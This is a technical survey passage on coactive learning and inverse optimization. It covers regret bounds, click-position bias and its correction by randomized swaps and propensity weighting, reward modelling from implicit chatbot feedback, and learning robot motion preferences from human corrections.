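A learner can do better by tracking which weights are still possible. In the earlier example, the preference for B over A means that the second weight is at least as large as the first. The preference for C over B means that the first weight is at least three-sevenths of the second. With weights from the middle of this range, such as (0.56, 0.83), the system would rank B above A and would show C in round 3, one round earlier than the perceptron did.

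In 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues used this idea in a learner that takes the centre of the region of weights still possible, so that every sizeable mistake removes a constant fraction of the region. This keeps total regret to the order of d log T. However, each choice adds another boundary to the region, so the calculations get slower as the data accumulate. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same rate with work per round that doesn't grow with T.

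*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) points out that with logarithmic growth, the resident's average loss would vanish, but the total would still rise without limit over a long enough career. Its algorithm, from September 2026, keeps the total below a fixed multiple of d for any number of rounds. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026), from the same month, lowers this bound to order √d, which is the best possible.

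Sakaue's algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because its bound on total regret is about two million times √d and it has no proven practical limit on computing time. It compares the options on each menu and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on those comparisons, rather than maintaining a single explicit estimate of the user's weights. A month later, Gupta and colleagues kept total regret below 13√d with an algorithm that maintains such an estimate, uses no randomness and runs in polynomial time.

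The newer algorithms differ from the perceptron mainly in the size of their steps. The perceptron adds the full difference in features whether it has had feedback about them once or a thousand times. The newer algorithms record which directions they have already explored, then take short steps along those and long steps along the rest. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm also deletes a record once the estimate has moved far from its value when the record was made. Earlier versions never deleted records, so they had to adjust their step sizes cautiously, which increased their regret by a factor of about √d.

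These results are consistent with the coactive lower bound. The proof that √d is best possible uses nearly the same construction, with a new feature in each round and random signs. But after d rounds, no new features are left. If the number of features grows with the number of rounds, √d becomes √T and the two lower bounds match.

Which guarantee is stronger depends on the number of features. If all feature lists and the true weights have length at most 1, the perceptron's limit on total regret is 2√T. With 100 features, Gupta and colleagues' limit is 130, and the perceptron's limit exceeds it after about 4,200 rounds. With a million features, the perceptron's limit stays lower for about 42 million rounds.

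The problem is easier still when the best option is always better than the others by a margin Δ. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) shows that total regret then stays below a multiple of 1/Δ², regardless of T. A finite total still allows infinitely many mistakes if they shrink fast enough. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gives conditions under which the learner makes only finitely many mistakes when options consist of whole numbers within fixed limits.

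### When the user's choice is not the best one

An attending physician may choose the best intervention nearly every time, but a searcher who clicks two results on the first page doesn't find the best ranking. Sakaue and colleagues show why suboptimal choices are a problem for inverse optimization. If someone always picks an option with no attributes, a learner can't learn anything about the weights from their choices and could keep losing utility relative to the best option forever.

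This is why Sakaue and colleagues, like the work described earlier, measure regret against what the user chose. Let S be the total utility the user loses over all rounds by not choosing the best option. For their basic method, they could show only that regret grows in proportion to S. They reduced this to about √(S · d log T), plus the usual d log T, by running several copies of the method with different learning rates and combining the results. Neither S nor the right learning rate has to be known beforehand. The algorithm in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* also removes the growth with log T.

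For example, a user who falls short by 0.1 per round has a total shortfall of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. The square root of that is about 32, so the learner's average loss relative to the user soon becomes small. The learner still loses about 0.1 per round relative to the best option, because it has learned to do roughly as well as the user.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) counts the user's wrong choices instead of adding up the utility they lose. It studies problems such as picking a fixed number of items from a list, where every choice reveals which items the user values more. If the choices together imply that X is better than Y, Y better than Z and Z better than X, at least one of them was wrong. The learner then discards what it has inferred and starts again. Its total regret is at most of order (C + 1) · d log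 d, where C is the number of wrong choices. The perceptron can't detect such a contradiction, because it keeps only its current weights.

Coactive learning seems to promise more than this, since regret against the best object can go to zero even when users never choose the best object. The two theories agree once we compare slack with shortfall. At α = 1, the slack in each round is exactly the user's shortfall, and the perceptron's bound becomes

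REG ≤ (average shortfall) + 2R‖w⋆‖/√T

This also guarantees only that the system will eventually do about as well as the user. Choosing a smaller α gives a stronger guarantee. In the earlier film example, a viewer who always closes a quarter of the gap to the best film falls short by 6 when shown the film worth 2, but by only 1.5 when shown one worth 8. At α = 0.25 the slack is zero in both cases, so the regret goes to zero. The feedback improves as the system does, because the user starts from what the system presents. Inverse optimization doesn't assume this about the user's errors.

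With this assumption, the newer guarantees carry over to coactive learning. Gupta and colleagues note that their argument only requires the returned option to be at least as good as the recommended one. Their limit of 13√d applies to the sum of the user's improvements. If the feedback is strictly α-informative, dividing by α gives a limit of 13√d/α on total regret against the best object, for any number of rounds. This answers the question from 2015 for users who never return anything worse than what they were shown. In the click study from the previous section, though, about one in ten inferred rankings was worse.

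### Choosing a variant

Shivaswamy and Joachims derived several other algorithms by replacing line 5 with updates from standard online learning.

| Algorithm | When to use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | As a first choice, especially with many features or noisy feedback | No settings |
| Batch | When feedback arrives too fast to update after every response | A batch size k |
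| Exponentiated | When only a few of many features matter to the user | The number of rounds and the largest feature value, known in advance |
| Convex | When the harm from a poor result isn't proportional to the utility lost | A bounded set that contains the true weights |
| Second-order | When feedback is reliable, features are few and large losses matter most | The same bounded set, and much more computation |

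The batch version adds up the updates from k rounds and applies them together. In the worst case, it needs k times as many rounds to reach the same regret. In simulations with batches of 10, 20 and 50, the slowdown was much smaller.

The exponentiated version multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, and its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Suppose there are 10,000 features with values of up to 1, and the user cares about only one. With α = 1 and no slack, the perceptron's bound can be as high as 200/√T, while the exponentiated version's is about 19/√T. The exponentiated version's weights have to be positive, so a feature that might count against an object has to appear twice, once with its sign reversed. In the simulations, this version did slightly better than the perceptron at first and about as well later.

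The convex version covers cases where one very bad result is worse than ten slightly disappointing ones. It takes smaller steps over time and moves the weights back into the permitted set whenever they leave it. Its guarantee is more sensitive to feedback errors than the perceptron's, because unusually good feedback in one round can't offset bad feedback in another.

The second-order version is for losses that curve upwards, such as the square of the lost utility. Like the newer algorithms for inverse optimization, it records which directions it has explored. Its average regret falls as (log T)/T when the feedback has no slack, but the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of features. Each round can also take time proportional to the cube of that number, so 1,000 features could take a million times as long as ten.

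In the simulations without noise, the total utility lost by the second-order version also grew only logarithmically. Shivaswamy and Joachims had no proof of this, because their theorem covered only curved losses. In 2025, Sakaue and colleagues introduced a method that uses an update from the same family, the online Newton step, and their proof covers plain utility when the user's choices are optimal. With noisy feedback, the second-order version lost most of its advantage over the convex version. It performed almost identically on web search and only somewhat better on films.

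### What the simulations found

Shivaswamy and Joachims ran all these tests with simulated users, based on the Yahoo search data and the MovieLens film ratings described earlier. In the tests without noise, the simulated user knew the true weights. A simulated searcher went down the list until they found five documents that, when moved to the top, improved the ranking by the required fraction α. The reported figures are averages over 20 random orderings of the queries for search, and over 3,020 simulated viewers for films.

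The researchers compared α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The bound allows ten times as much regret at 0.1 as at 1, but the actual difference was far smaller, particularly for search. One reason is that α sets only a minimum. A searcher who needs to close a tenth of the gap may close half of it by moving five good documents to the top. In every case, regret dropped substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds and approached zero.

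The slack term in the bound explains why regret on web search levelled off above zero in the noisy version, where searchers followed the actual ratings. Regret levelled off slightly higher when searchers considered the top 25 documents instead of the top ten, because their feedback was worse. The ratings contain errors, and picking the five highest-rated documents from a longer list gives more chances to pick one whose rating is too high.

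The perceptron also performed well against two other methods. One was a ranking support vector machine, which Joachims had used in 2002 and which fits its weights to all past comparisons. The researchers refitted it whenever the data had grown by 10%. For one ordering of the search data, it took about 20 hours, while the perceptron took about 20 minutes (the 2012 paper gives 30). The difference was smaller on the film data, where the support vector machine took 260 seconds per viewer and the perceptron took 125.

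The support vector machine's extra computation didn't produce better results. With noisy feedback, the perceptron had lower regret over most of the run on both datasets. Without noise, it was much better on films and about equal on search. This is somewhat surprising because the support vector machine can use every comparison many times, while the perceptron uses each only once.

The other method, the dueling algorithm from the first section, needed hundreds of times as many rounds on web search, with or without noise. It also did much worse on films, where the simulated viewer only said which of two films was better.

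These experiments test the algorithms more than the assumptions about people. The simulated users had fixed tastes, and the searchers in the noisy version examined all the top results regardless of order. Real searchers give more attention to the results the system places first, and this bias in their clicks can make the perceptron unstable.

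## Correcting for what the system chose to show

Suppose a search engine always shows result A above result B. Everyone looks at the first position, but only half look at the second. A appeals to 40% of the users who see it and B to 60%, and users click whatever appeals to them. A then gets clicks from 40% of users and B from only 30%. A system that counts clicks would rate A as better and keep it on top, where it would continue to get more clicks.

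Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked corrects the mistake. A stays at 40% (40% / 1), and B rises to 60% (30% / 0.5). But a click log doesn't record who looked.

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) defines presentation bias as the influence of a result's position, rather than its relevance, on whether people click it. Radlinski and Joachims measured this bias on a search engine for arXiv, an archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result on about 5% of queries, but when the engine moved its fiftieth result to first or second place, they clicked that result more than 5% of the time.

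### Why the preference perceptron becomes unstable

The click rules described earlier give the top result no credit for its position, but every comparison they produce ranks a result above one that was shown higher. Radlinski and Joachims point out that reversing the ranking would satisfy all of these comparisons.

This is a problem for a learner that has already found the right order. In the example, B is the better result. If A is on top, 60% of users pass over it, half of those look at B, and 60% of those click it, so 18% of users click only B. If B is on top, 8% click only A. After either kind of click, the coactive rule reverses the two results, and the preference perceptron updates its weights. Users who click the top result, or both, cause no update.

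While B is on top, every update wrongly favors A. Suppose the perceptron has a separate weight for each result and starts with B on top. After about 12 rounds, someone clicks only A, and A moves to the top. About six rounds later, someone clicks only B, and B moves back to the top. The system shows the wrong order about 31% of the time, however long it runs. Even if earlier learning had given B a lead of 20 updates, stray clicks on A would use it up in about 250 rounds, because nothing adds to the lead while B is on top.

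The same thing happens with many pairs of results. If half of the pairs are in the right order, about 31% of the updates are wrong. If 90% are in the right order, 80% of the updates are wrong, and in a perfect ranking all of them are. The closer a ranking is to optimal, the larger the share of feedback that is noise. The perceptron's regret bound accounts for this, because updates away from a perfect ranking count as persistent slack.

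*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (Raman, Joachims and colleagues, 2013) showed that existing coactive learning algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when real feedback contains substantial bias and noise. Its new algorithm, which shows users slightly altered rankings, substantially outperformed the existing ones on benchmark data and in a user study on a live search engine.

### Swapping neighbouring results

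A small alteration is enough. Radlinski and Joachims had already designed a scheme called FairPairs, which only swaps neighbours:

1. Toss a coin to decide whether to pair the results as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on.
2. Swap the two results in each pair with a probability of 50%.
3. Show the ranking and record the clicks.
4. Count each click on the lower result of a pair as a vote for it over the result above.

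A coactive learner can then take the ranking it showed, swap the two results in every pair that received a vote, and use the new ranking as the improved object. No result moves more than one place.

In the example, when B is the lower result it gets a vote in 30% of rounds, compared with 20% for A when A is lower. Each is the lower result half the time, so B gains about five more votes than A per hundred rounds. After 1,000 rounds B is about 50 votes ahead, and a few stray clicks no longer matter. Position still affects clicks, but it affects both results equally, because each can get a vote only when it is in the lower position.

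The proof that the votes reveal the better result requires two assumptions about users. First, their clicks must depend on how relevant the results are, not on which particular documents they are. This fails if people skip a good paper because they have already read it. Second, replacing a result with a better one must affect clicks on that result more than it affects clicks on the one below.

To check the second assumption, Radlinski and Joachims ran FairPairs on the arXiv search engine for about three months and recorded 48,976 clicks on 44,399 queries. They had no relevance judgments, so they randomly swapped one of the top eight results with the fiftieth, which they expected to be worse. When the fiftieth result was the lower one in a pair, it got significantly fewer clicks than the top results did in that position. When it was the upper one, people were also slightly less likely to click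 the result below it, perhaps because a poor result made them give up. This effect was much smaller than the first, as the proof requires.

### What the swaps do to regret

Raman and colleagues proved bounds on the average regret of their algorithm. To see how swaps enter such a bound, we can return to the perceptron's proof. One of its steps used the fact that the system presents the object with the highest score, which stops the weights from growing too fast. A swapped ranking has a lower score than that. If the swaps lower the score by at most Ω per round on average, the rest of the proof still works and gives

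expected REG ≤ (average slack)/α + √(4R² + 2Ω) · ‖w⋆‖/(α√T)

With Ω = 0, this is the original bound. With R = 1 and Ω = 1, the second term, which shrinks with time, is about 22% larger. Moderate swapping therefore increases that term only a little, and it can lower the slack because users can now correct real mistakes as well as introduce new ones.

The scores grow with the weights, however, so Ω stays fixed only if the learner swaps less often as it becomes more confident. When swaps are rare, the vote counts again depend on how often each order was shown. Suppose that in 100 rounds the system puts B on top 90 times and A on top 10 times. B gets 3 votes from the 10 rounds with A on top (30%), and A gets 18 votes from the 90 rounds with B on top (20%). The learner can correct for this by dividing each count by the share of rounds shown in the corresponding order, which gives 30 for B and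 20 for A.

Randomizing only where the order is still in doubt also limits how much the shuffling worsens the results. *PairRank* (2021) describes a learner that groups documents into blocks and shuffles them only within a block. It treats a pair's order as settled once the lower confidence limit on the estimated probability that one document is preferred to the other is above 50%. Its regret therefore comes only from shuffling documents whose order is still uncertain.

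### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

The correction in the opening example needs only an estimate of how likely people are to look at each position, so it works even when the rankings aren't random. Statisticians call this probability a propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting. A click in a position that 20% of users examine counts as five clicks, because for every person who saw and clicked the result, about four others would have clicked it if they had looked.

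Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used this to evaluate a new ranking from clicks on an old one. They wanted the relevant results to be as high as possible, so they measured a ranking by the sum of their positions. If the old ranking showed a result in position r, where users look with probability p(r), and someone clicked it, the estimate is

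estimated loss = Σ (position in the new ranking) / p(r), summed over the clicked results

A relevant result enters this sum only if the user looked at it, which happens with probability p(r). Dividing by p(r) cancels that probability, so the estimate is right on average. The formula uses only clicked results, so we don't need to know whether the user disliked an unclicked result or never saw it. It also works when no query repeats.

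The system has to move some results to estimate the propensities. For a random sample of searches, it swaps the top result with the one in position r, then compares how often people click the original top result in each position. If they click it 40% of the time at the top and 8% of the time in position five, position five gets a fifth as much attention as the top. These relative values are enough, because multiplying all the propensities by the same number doesn't change which ranking scores best.

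Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen position among the first 21. The estimated propensity fell to about 0.12 at the bottom of this range. They then trained a ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks, with weights applied, and tested it by mixing its results with those of another ranking. Against the engine's hand-made ranking, it won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

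The method still works when people click some irrelevant results, provided that people who look at a result are always more likely to click it if it is relevant, and that the probability of clicking either kind of result after looking at it doesn't depend on its position. The second condition fails when people trust the top results, because they are then more likely to click a poor result if it is at the top. Joachims and colleagues note that the model can include separate click probabilities for each position, but their basic version doesn't.

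### When the weights are too large

Suppose B is far down the list, where only 1% of users look. Out of 1,000 users, about ten see it and six click. Each click counts as 100, so the estimate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which is correct. But one click more or less changes the estimate by ten percentage points, and its standard error is about 24 points. In second place, where half the users look, the standard error is about three points. The estimate is unbiased in both positions, but the lower position needs about 70 times as much data for the same precision.

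The usual safeguard, called clipping, is to raise any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.1, no click counts as more than ten. The standard error for B falls from 24 points to 2.4, but the estimate also falls, from 60% to 6%. This is an extreme case, and a lower floor would distort the estimate less. A floor of 1 removes the weights altogether.

Simulations by Joachims and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off. With few clicks, the unweighted learner did better than the weighted one, and clipping helped. With more clicks, the weighted learner came close to one trained on the complete, error-free relevance ratings. The unweighted learner hardly improved, because more data reduces random error but not bias.

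They also tested the learner with wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones did limited harm, and the results were still much better than when the bias was ignored. Underestimating them could be harmful because it gives a few clicks very large weights. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to overestimate how far down the list people look.

Another safeguard is to estimate from logged clicks whether a new ranking improves on the current one before users see it, and to keep the current one if the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. This check is weakest when the two rankings differ most, because the estimate then depends on clicks from rarely examined positions, which have large weights.

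### Silence after a chatbot's response

A chatbot usually gives one response at a time, so whether the user sees it doesn't depend on its position in a list. But a missing copy is still ambiguous, much like a missing click in a ranked list. Someone who copies a response probably liked it, while someone who doesn't may have disliked it or may have found it useful and moved on.

People also react to some responses more than others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that users often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document but rarely copy anything from open conversation. A learner that counts the lack of a reaction as dislike would wrongly conclude that people dislike conversation.

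Their method, ImplicitRM, treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts: the user likes the response, and the user is in a situation where they would act on that. This gives four groups, and only one of them produces a copy. The other three (liked but wouldn't act, disliked but would have acted, disliked and wouldn't act) all look like silence. If m is the probability that the user likes a response and t the probability that they would act, then

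P(the user liked it, given silence) = m(1 − t) / (1 − mt)

Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational responses. If they would copy 90% of the factual answers they like, there is only a 13% chance that they liked one they didn't copy. If they would copy 5% of the conversational responses they like, that chance is 59%, almost the same as before.

ImplicitRM learns both probabilities from the text of the prompt and the response, using two small networks on top of a language model whose weights stay fixed. It starts with rough estimates of m and t and uses them to calculate how likely each silent case is to belong to each group. It then trains both networks with these probabilities as labels, so a silent case with a 59% chance of being liked counts as 59% positive and 41% negative. It uses the improved estimates to recalculate the group probabilities, then trains again.

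Wang and colleagues prove that this training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to satisfy because the groups depend on the preferences the method is trying to learn. Copies alone determine only the product of m and t. If users copy 30% of one kind of response, they may like 30% and copy all of those, or like 60% and copy half of those. Swapping m and t leaves the formula for a copy unchanged, so something else has to distinguish them, such as the starting point of the training or what the language model already represents about quality. Ratings from a random sample of users would distinguish them more reliably.

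The method also assumes that copying a response always means approval, so it misreads someone who copies a wrong answer to complain about it. Its estimates depend on the prompt and the response, but not on the person. If the people who copy a lot prefer short answers and the people who never copy prefer long ones, the model will learn to favour short answers.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets whose responses were already labeled for helpfulness, overall quality or harmfulness. They treated these labels as the true preferences and hid some of the positive ones to simulate users who gave no feedback. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method's predictions explain.

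| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods also do this. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them was small, and on the first two datasets another method had a lower average absolute error. Both parts of ImplicitRM still contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers stopped the method from allowing that a silent user might be satisfied, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning how the chance of acting varies.

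The correction helps most when reactions are rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the simple method's when 10% of the liked responses received a reaction, but only about 0.10 higher when 90% did. Ordinary chatbot use is probably closer to the 10% case.

Wang and colleagues then trained language models using the learned preferences. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, when trained with ImplicitRM, and 0.84 when training counted silence as dislike. These results show that the method can recover hidden labels when simulated users behave roughly as it assumes. None of the tests used reactions from real users, whose reasons for copying or staying silent are more varied.

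### Randomizing or reweighting

In *To Model or to Intervene*, Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019) compared the two remedies for search on the Yahoo data, using up to a million simulated sessions. The randomizing method drew each ranking partly by chance, with high-scoring documents more likely to be near the top, and learned by comparing clicked and unclicked documents. The reweighting methods learned from clicks on a fixed ranking and received the exact propensities, which a real system would have to estimate.

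| Simulated users | Better method |
|---|---|
| Moderate position bias, fairly accurate clicks | Reweighting |
| Moderate position bias, almost random clicks | Randomizing |
| Strong position bias | Randomizing |
| Users see only the top ten results | Randomizing |

The almost random users clicked 40% of the worthless results they saw and 60% of the perfect ones. With these clicks and no limit on how far down users could look, the reweighting methods produced rankings worse than the one they had started from, and didn't recover within a million sessions. This surprised Jagerman and colleagues, because the simulation satisfied all the assumptions of the theory. But a method that is right on average can still produce bad rankings if its error in any single dataset is large.

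The last row has a different cause. If nobody can see the eleventh result, its propensity is zero and it gets no clicks to reweight. Users can see it only if the ranking changes.

Randomizing makes results worse for users at first, substantially so in the simulations. The randomized rankings overtook the original one within 1,000 sessions when clicks were perfect, 2,000 when they were fairly accurate and 21,000 when they were almost random. A search engine with a million sessions a day would reach 21,000 in half an hour, but one with 100 a day would need seven months, and its users would have poorer results for most of that time.

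Reweighting has almost no effect on users while the data accumulate, except during the short experiment that estimates the propensities. The risk comes when the new ranking goes live. Jagerman and colleagues also simulated a system that replaced its ranking with the latest learned one every 200,000 sessions. The replacements did no harm when clicks were fairly accurate, and they helped substantially when users saw only the top ten results, because each new ranking showed different documents. With almost random clicks, each replacement made the next round of data worse.

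A large service with noisy clicks can usually randomize the order of its results, and swapping only adjacent results keeps the effect on each user small. Reweighting suits a service with few users, reliable clicks and results that people mostly see. A chatbot has no adjacent results to swap, but it can ask randomly chosen users for a rating, whether or not they reacted, which shows how many of those who didn't react were satisfied.

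Bias that remains after either correction can still be detected in the log. The most direct check is to compare a result's corrected click rates across the positions where it appeared. In the opening example, B's corrected rate should be 60% in both places. If it is 60% at the top and 75% in second place, the system has assumed that 40% of users look at the second position when 50% do. Inserting a result known to be poor, as Radlinski and Joachims did with the fiftieth, also tests for leftover bias, because its corrected rate should be low wherever it appears.

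If the learned ranking mostly reproduces the order in the log, the learner may be counting attention as approval. If it mostly reverses that order, the learner may be relying on comparisons that could only favor the lower-ranked result. For weighted clicks, repeating the training with a different clipping floor is a useful check. If the best ranking changes, a few heavily weighted clicks are probably determining it. The builder should also count the results that no user has had a chance to see, because the log contains no evidence of whether they are any good.

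## Learning from corrections to plans and robot motions

Someone correcting a robot's path or a travel plan can change it directly, while a searcher can only choose among existing results. If a robot arm is about to carry a knife past a vase of flowers, a person can take hold of the arm and move it further from the vase. The new path may never have been among the robot's options.

### From a moved waypoint to a comparison

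A trajectory is the whole course of a motion. Planners usually represent it as a series of waypoints, each giving the position of every joint. People can teach a robot by demonstrating a good trajectory, but this is hard with a seven-jointed arm because they must get every joint right at every moment.

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) asked users only to improve on a path the robot had planned. Their system plans several paths and shows them in a simulator, starting with the one it scores highest. The user can click the first path that is better than the top one, or hold the robot's wrist and move a single waypoint. Holding the wrist makes the motors cancel the arm's weight.

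Clicking a path on the list and moving a waypoint both yield a comparison. If the robot plans to move the knife through waypoints 1, 2 and 4, and the user moves waypoint 2 to a new position 3, then the path 1–3–4 is better than the path 1–2–4. Moving a waypoint also works when the paths are ranked correctly but all of them are bad, so the user has no better path to click.

The features determine what the robot can transfer to other tasks. Jain and colleagues used 75 features for the motion: 27 for the arm's posture, 28 for how the carried item tilts and shakes, and 20 for its distance from surfaces and from the goal. Other features describe what the item passes near or over. Each item has labels, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, and every pair of labels has its own weights for distance and for whether one item is directly above the other. If a user steers a glass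 of water around a laptop, the correction changes the weights for liquids near electronics, and the robot uses the same weights when it moves a bowl of soup near a phone.

Jain and colleagues update the weights with the preference perceptron. The robot can't search every possible path, so it scores a random sample. The perceptron's guarantee assumes the robot presents the highest-scoring path, but a path made by hand may score higher than any in the sample. This loosens the bound in the same way that swapping search results does.

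Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tested the method on 16 grocery checkout tasks and 35 household tasks. Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5. The table shows the rating of the path each method ranked first, divided by the highest rating available. For the two learning methods, the figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback on a new task.

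| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learns, treating each correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Learns, treating each correction as a better path | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Both learning methods received the same kind of feedback. The one that treated corrections as optimal accumulated contradictory examples, because users kept improving on paths it had assumed were the best. The methods also update their weights differently, so this may not explain the whole gap between them.

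Five people then trained a Baxter robot on ten checkout tasks each, until they were satisfied. On average, they clicked on a better path three times per task, moved two waypoints and spent 5.5 minutes. They moved waypoints more often on the harder tasks. On average, they rated the paths of robots they had trained 3.8 out of 5, and the paths of robots other people had trained 3.6. With five users, this difference is too small to show that the robots had learned personal tastes rather than what most people want when a robot handles knives and eggs.

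### A push as evidence about the objective

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, which combines conference papers from 2017 and 2018, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) let people correct a robot during its motion rather than beforehand. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so someone who wants a cup carried lower has to hold the arm down all the way. Losey and colleagues instead used the push to update the robot's weights and immediately replanned the rest of the motion.

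A push is a force at one moment, so the system first has to turn it into a trajectory. It bends the planned trajectory y in the direction of the push, keeping the ends fixed and letting neighbouring points follow smoothly. The result, ȳ, stands for what the person intended. Losey and colleagues then assume that people favour trajectories with high utility but avoid pushing harder than they need to:

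P(ȳ given y and w) ∝ exp(w · φ(ȳ) − λ‖ȳ − y‖²)

Here λ sets how much effort counts. Turning this into a proper probability requires adding up the right-hand side over all possible trajectories, which takes too long while someone is pushing. With an approximation around the planned trajectory, the logarithm of the probability becomes

w · [φ(ȳ) − φ(y)] − λ‖ȳ − y‖²

The effort term doesn't contain the weights, so it drops out when we look for the most probable ones. The robot also starts with weights w₀, and a penalty keeps the estimate close to them. After several pushes, the best estimate maximises

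Σ w · [φ(ȳ) − φ(y)] − ‖w − w₀‖² / (2η)

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = w₀ + η Σ [φ(ȳ) − φ(y)]. Each push therefore changes the weights by

w ← w + η [φ(ȳ) − φ(y)]

This is the preference perceptron with a step size η. The step size matters here because the robot's weights don't all start at zero. If η is small, a person has to push the robot many times to override the initial weights.

The two derivations justify the same update differently. The coactive learning derivation guarantees low regret if the slack is small, whatever causes the errors. The probabilistic derivation shows that the update is the best guess if people push roughly as the formula assumes, but it gives no limit on regret. It also depends heavily on the penalty, because the approximate formula would otherwise favour ever larger weights.

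### Clumsy pushes

Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident. If the push changes the height feature by 0.5 and the tilt feature by 0.2, the update changes both weights, and the person has to push again to correct the tilt.

Losey and colleagues address this by changing only the weight of the feature that changed most, which is height here. They assume that a person tries to fix one thing at a time and can fix another a moment later. The features need comparable scales, or the largest change may just reflect the choice of units. In the perceptron's proof, a change in a feature the user doesn't care about lengthens the weight vector without bringing its direction closer to that of the true weights, so leaving that change out of the update removes noise.

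In a simulation, a person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. They had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all the weights, and in 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The two robots behaved identically when the person's pushes were perfectly aimed. Updating one weight at a time fails when the accidental change is the largest, and it discards information when the person meant to change two things at once.

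Ten people tried the learning robot and an ordinary one that sprang back after each push. They had to get the robot to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. They pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less time. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, and the ordinary robot at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable.

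Another twelve people compared the two update rules. When the robot started with the wrong weights for both height and tilt, updating one weight at a time brought them closer to the right values. When only the height weight was wrong, this rule kept the tilt weight more accurate but learned the height weight less accurately. It caused fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the regret of the motion didn't differ significantly between the rules.

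In both studies, the researchers chose the desired motion and showed it to the participants first. The results therefore show that people can teach a robot a given objective by pushing it, but not whether the robot would learn people's own preferences.

### When people step in

The timing of a push is also informative, because the person had let the robot continue until then. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) forms two kinds of comparison from 876 corrections by 120 people. The first, the coactive comparison, ranks the corrected motion above the rest of the planned one. The second ranks earlier moments above later ones in the lead-up to the correction, on the assumption that people step in after watching a motion get worse. A variant lets the value rise to a peak before falling, since a robot may do well before it goes wrong.

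Comparisons from after the push were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it were good for predicting corrections. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people who weren't in the training data. These tests are indirect because nobody can observe how much a person values each motion.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who believed that the robot was learning from them when it was following preset waypoints. This is a limitation of large datasets of this kind, because people may correct a robot differently when their earlier corrections visibly work.

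### When the expert can make only small repairs

For many problems, nobody can find the best plan. A delivery route with 20 stops can be ordered in about 60 quadrillion ways. A dispatcher may notice that reconnecting two legs would shorten the route, but can't search all the alternatives. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore measure success on such problems by the expert's effort instead of by regret. Their expert keeps making small repairs as long as each one adds at least κ to the utility. The number of repairs, C, measures the expert's effort in that round of learning.

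The preference perceptron keeps the average cost below 2R‖w⋆‖/(κ√T). Multiplying each update by C, so that plans needing more repairs count for more, gives a stronger guarantee. The squared length of the weights is then at most 4R² ΣC², and their overlap with the true weights is at least κ ΣC². Since the overlap can't exceed the product of the lengths,

κ ΣC² ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖ √(ΣC²), and so ΣC² ≤ 4R²‖w⋆‖²/κ²

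The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If R and ‖w⋆‖ are 1 and κ is 0.1, at most 400 plans will ever need repair. This is consistent with the proof that regret can't fall faster than 1/√T in general, because each correction in that proof's construction gains only 2/√T. With more than 400 rounds, the gain is below 0.1, so this expert wouldn't make the correction.

The proof requires the repaired plan to score lower than the system's own plan under the current weights. If the final version doesn't score lower, the learner can use the last intermediate version that does. The limit then applies to the number of plans that need repair, but not to the total number of repairs.

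A plan that takes an expert little effort to correct isn't necessarily good, because the expert stops when no small repair helps, even if a completely different route would be much better. So although effort is the right measure for a tool meant to save experts work, it is a poor measure of plan quality.

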